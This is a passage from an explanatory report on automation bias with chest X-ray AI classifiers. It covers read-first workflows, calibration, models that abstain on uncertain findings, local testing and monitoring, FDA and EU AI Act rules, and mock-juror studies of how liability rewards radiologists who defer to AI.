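People can also abandon an answer they have already given. Rainey and colleagues tested student radiographers who judged every bone X-ray before they saw any AI output, and the students' accuracy still fell on the examinations the AI got wrong.

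Having radiologists read the film before they see the AI's output also conflicts with two popular uses of AI. If software moves suspicious films up the queue, a film's position already reveals the result. If software drafts the report, reading the film first uses up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

### Prompts and training

A prompt can require doctors to check the image as they decide, for example by asking them to mark the edge of the lung before accepting the classifier's finding of a pneumothorax. The best-known test of this idea comes from outside medicine. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to swap ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These groups accepted wrong advice less often than people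 who saw the advice with an explanation, but participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings.

Radiologists might respond differently, since they have far more skill at their task and far less time. They may also soon start clicking through a prompt automatically if it appears 100 times a day.

Another option is to show doctors the software's mistakes before they start using it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, recommends identifying the situations in which a system tends to fail and covering them in staff training. This is expert advice rather than an experimental result.

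Some experimental support comes from industrial control. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but some risk of following a wrong diagnosis remained. A radiology department could similarly show doctors the software's errors on its own films. A specific lesson, such as "this software misses pneumothoraces when there is no drain", will probably help more than a general warning, because doctors will know which advice to doubt.

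### Confidence that means what it says

Software can also show a confidence score for each finding. This helps only if the score is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of findings given 80% confidence are actually present. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee calibration, because AUROC depends only on how the films are ranked. Halving every probability would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

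A classifier's probabilities can be calibrated overall and still mislead doctors about a particular group of patients. For example, a classifier might give each of 100 films an 80% chance of pneumothorax. Of the 75 patients whose films show a chest drain, 70 have a pneumothorax. Of the 25 without a drain, only 10 have a pneumothorax. The 80% is correct across all 100 patients, but the true figure for those without a drain is 40%.

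Calibration can also fail when software moves to a new hospital. Suppose that 10% of films at the first hospital show a pneumothorax, and that a score of 80% is accurate there. At a second hospital where the rate is 2%, the same evidence would justify a probability of only about 42%.

The closest test of calibration with doctors is an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists saw a real classifier's probabilities and did not become more accurate on average. The experiment didn't compare calibrated probabilities with uncalibrated ones, so it can't show how much calibration matters. But it suggests that calibrated probabilities aren't enough, because radiologists also need to know how much of the evidence behind them they have already taken into account.

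### Letting the model decline to answer

Software can withhold doubtful answers instead of showing them with low confidence. The earlier formula for the benefit and harm of advice suggests a threshold. In the example given with it, advice did more harm than good once it was wrong more than 21% of the time. If the probabilities are calibrated, the software should therefore give no answer when its probability for a finding is between 21% and 79%. This assumes that doctors respond to advice on doubtful films as they do on others, which may not be true.

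Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, describes a study in *Scientific Reports* of a DenseNet-121 that can decline to answer about one finding while still answering about the others. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, describe what appears to be an earlier version of the same work. The model measures its uncertainty about each finding with the binary entropy

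$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

where *p* is its probability for the finding. Entropy is highest, at about 0.69, when *p* is 50%, and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 100%. The model withholds its answer when the entropy exceeds a threshold that the team set on separate films. For oedema on the NIH films the threshold was 0.68, so the model withheld probabilities between about 42% and 58%.

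The table gives the oedema results from the 2025 version.

| Source of films | Oedema answers withheld | AUROC on all films | AUROC on answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | 15.0% | 0.756 | 0.788 |
| NIH | 29.4% | 0.691 | 0.679 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.9% | 0.752 | 0.754 |

On the NIH films, the model withheld more than a quarter of its oedema answers and did slightly worse on the rest, possibly because it was poorly calibrated. If 29.4% of the films really had at least a 42% chance of oedema, at least 12% of all the NIH films should have shown it, but the rate was 1.6% in the pooled collections the team used.

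The later results look better. According to Yesil, having the model withhold 30% of its answers on NIH films raised balanced accuracy by 0.07 to 0.09 for all four findings and cut the balanced error by 25–36%. A summary of a June 2026 revision, ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (2026), gives a wider range of 0.04 to 0.09. Yesil's figures imply a balanced accuracy of roughly 80% on the answers the model still gave, so a doctor would still see many wrong answers.

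Neither version tested doctors. A doctor can't accept an answer that the software withholds, but then has to read the film unaided, and these are presumably among the harder films. Doctors might also take a withheld answer to mean that the film is normal, or trust the remaining answers too much because they assume the software has removed the doubtful ones.

More fundamentally, abstention can catch only the errors a model makes with low confidence. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found that models combining several kinds of clinical data could be uncertain when right and confident when wrong, particularly for under-represented conditions. Fracture could easily be such a condition, since it is rare in the training data.

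Shortcuts produce confident errors too. The drain detector described earlier gave every film without a drain a 2% chance of pneumothorax. Those predictions have very low entropy, so withholding high-entropy predictions would never catch the detector's errors on untreated pneumothoraces.

### Predicting disagreement

Sharma and colleagues tried a different warning. They trained a model to predict from a film how often AI systems and radiologists would disagree about it. If the predicted disagreement was high, the hospital could hide the AI's answer or send the film to a second reader.

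On average, the model predicted 35.1% disagreement between AI and radiologists, close to the actual rate of 32.3%. For oedema, it predicted 32.4% and the actual rate was 28.5%. The team gave no figure for fracture.

But a model that predicted 35.1% for every film would have matched the overall average equally well. The predictions tracked the actual rates across findings, which is more encouraging, although a list of average rates by finding could do the same. To be useful, the model has to identify which oedema films the AI will get wrong, and these averages don't show whether it does. The model predicted disagreement among radiologists less well. It predicted the most disagreement (39.2%) about whether a film had no finding, which was where radiologists disagreed least (26.4%).

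The same data give a reason not to use one AI system to check another. On pneumothorax, the three AI systems disagreed with each other 20.9% of the time but with radiologists 34.0% of the time. If the systems make the same errors, their agreement would falsely reassure a doctor.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that warnings of this kind could reduce automation bias, but they did not show any to doctors.

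### Testing on the hospital's own films

The remedies so far depend on doctors or models detecting errors as they happen, but a hospital can also look for errors in advance. Brady and colleagues recommend testing software on local films before anyone uses it, because scanners, patients and the frequency of disease may differ from those in the maker's tests. They consider the share of flags that are correct more relevant to radiologists than AUROC.

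The share of a classifier's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the disease is. If pneumothorax software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, 64% of its flags will be correct when 10% of films show a pneumothorax, but only 14% will be when 1% do. Brady and colleagues therefore suggest that a hospital might run pneumothorax software only on inpatients, among whom the condition is more common.

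This would reduce false alarms, but it could also hide a shortcut. Inpatients are the most likely to have drains, so software that relied on drains to detect pneumothoraces would do well in this group. Scoring pneumothoraces without a drain separately would reveal the problem, but someone would have to record which test films show a drain.

Estimating the software's sensitivity precisely also takes many films. In the hypothetical hospital used earlier, 20 of every 1,000 films showed an untreated pneumothorax. If the software found 12 of those 20 (60%), its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. With 100 such cases and the same detection rate, the range would narrow to roughly 50–70%, but finding 100 cases would take about 5,000 films.

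The hospital should handle oedema on PA films the same way. For rib fractures, it should use patients who also had a CT scan, because plain-film reports are a poor reference standard.

Brady and colleagues add that frequency is only part of an error's risk. A hospital should also ask how likely staff are to notice and correct the error, and how badly it could hurt the patient. Staff are unlikely to notice or correct a missed pneumothorax, because no flag appears to make them suspicious, and the miss could badly hurt the patient.

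The statement is too optimistic in claiming that, because a radiologist reviews the output of nearly all approved software, users typically catch its errors before the report is final. The experiments described earlier suggest otherwise, at least for plausible errors.

### Monitoring after installation

A model's accuracy can change after a good local test if the hospital buys a new scanner, starts seeing different patients or installs a new version of the software. Brady and colleagues describe a breast-screening product whose update changed the recall rate so much that users had to reset its threshold. They recommend re-evaluating every model at least once a year and, between evaluations, watching for changes in equipment, imaging protocols and patients. They also cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly check their software's accuracy.

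Overreliance inflates software's apparent accuracy under the easiest monitoring method, which compares its answers with radiologists' final reports. Suppose the software is wrong on 100 of 1,000 films, and radiologists accept half of those errors along with all the correct answers. The reports contradict the software 50 times, so it appears to be 95% accurate when it is 90% accurate. If radiologists grow more trusting and accept 80 of the errors, its apparent accuracy rises to 98% because they are catching fewer mistakes.

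An answer that doesn't depend on the software avoids this problem. A radiologist who hasn't seen the software's output could reread a random sample of films, or the hospital could use later CT scans. A department that records doctors' opinions before they see the software's advice would already have an independent reading of every film. This is a good argument for having doctors read the film first, even if doing so has little direct effect on accuracy.

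Brady and colleagues also suggest running the software regularly on a fixed set of test films. This would reveal the effect of an update, but not of a new scanner or a change in patients, because the test films stay the same.

The American College of Radiology has since set up ARCH-AI, a recognition programme for sites that follow such practices, and Assess-AI, a registry that lets hospitals compare results. Local monitoring still matters, because a national average could look stable while one hospital's results got worse.

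### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates chest X-ray classifiers as medical devices. In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles on transparency. Under these principles, developers should tell users what a device is for, how well it performs, where its data have gaps or biases and, when available, the logic behind its output. FDA draft guidance from January 2025 is more detailed and covers how performance varies between groups of patients. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and neither document sets a limit on how often doctors may accept a device's errors.

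In December 2024 the FDA also finalised guidance that lets a maker obtain authorisation in advance for planned changes to its software. Makers can fix faults more easily this way, but a hospital could receive a substantially different model without a new FDA review. Hospitals therefore have more reason to repeat their own tests.

The European Union's AI Act addresses overreliance on high-risk AI. This category includes AI medical devices that need an outside assessment, which should cover most software that diagnoses from X-rays. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the system. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

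Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028. Under either timetable, they do not yet apply to chest X-ray software in December 2026.

Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much by itself, because a doctor who knows all about it can still miss a rib fracture that the software missed. The Act would do more for patients if regulators interpreted "able to override" as requiring makers to show how often doctors actually override wrong advice.

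### How liability could reward deference

A doctor who spots a likely AI error still has to decide whether to contradict the software, and may worry about how that would look in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, November 2026) reports on experiments with mock jurors that suggest this worry is reasonable.

In the main experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, and decided whether the radiologist was liable (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Only the information about AI varied. The table gives the results for the brain bleed, as reported by 2 Minute Medicine (2025).

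| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and participants saw how often its negative results are wrong | 34.0% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

How often participants sided with the patient did not differ significantly between having no AI and having an AI that also missed the bleed. They sided with the patient clearly more often when the radiologist had contradicted a correct AI. In the chest case, which Bettelheim describes as a missed lung cancer on CT, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

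This gives radiologists a reason to accept positive flags even when they doubt them. If they wrongly dismiss a flag, jurors will probably judge them more harshly than if there had been no software. If they accept a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary scan, and a lawsuit is much less likely. Radiologists who respond to this incentive would order more follow-up scans without becoming better at reading films. Bernstein, who led the study, told Bettelheim he was concerned about this kind of defensive medicine. In his earlier experiment, radiologists accepted more false alarms when the AI result would stay on file, which is some evidence that they do respond to the incentive.

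One proposed remedy is to tell jurors about AI error rates, which Bernstein says makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict AI. But the third row of the table shows that participants also became more forgiving of a radiologist who had missed the bleed along with the AI. If the published error rate protects doctors who accept a wrong "normal", it could encourage them to accept more of these errors.

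The reading workflow also affects how jurors judge a radiologist's mistake. In a follow-up experiment, 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the second reading protected the doctor without helping the patient. The experiment can't separate the effect of reading first from that of reading twice, and AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether a double reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

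Still, this is one of the few cases where the legal incentive favours a plausible safeguard. Grayson Baird, a co-author, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists currently have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too serious. If an earlier independent reading makes those consequences less serious, radiologists may feel freer to reject a flag they don't believe.

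The incentive may extend beyond imaging and American juries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. The AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard chemotherapy dose, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. All three groups considered it more reasonable to accept a standard recommendation than to reject it. German courts rely heavily on medical experts, so the physicians' answers matter there as jurors' answers do in the United States.

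Rejecting a standard recommendation also means giving a non-standard dose, so part of that difference could come from the dose itself. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose removes this problem. On a seven-point scale, the US participants rated a non-standard dose at 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. They rated the standard dose at 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when it had not. In both cases, ratings were about 0.4 points higher when the dose matched the AI's recommendation.

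All of these participants judged short, invented cases, whereas real jurors would hear days of evidence from experts on both sides. Bettelheim reports few legal precedents so far. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what doctors have reason to fear than of how courts will rule.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The effect on overreliance would depend on the wording. A law that protected doctors only when they had followed the software would make deferring to it even safer. A law that also protected doctors who examined the film, recorded a reason and overruled the software would remove some of the pressure to agree with it.
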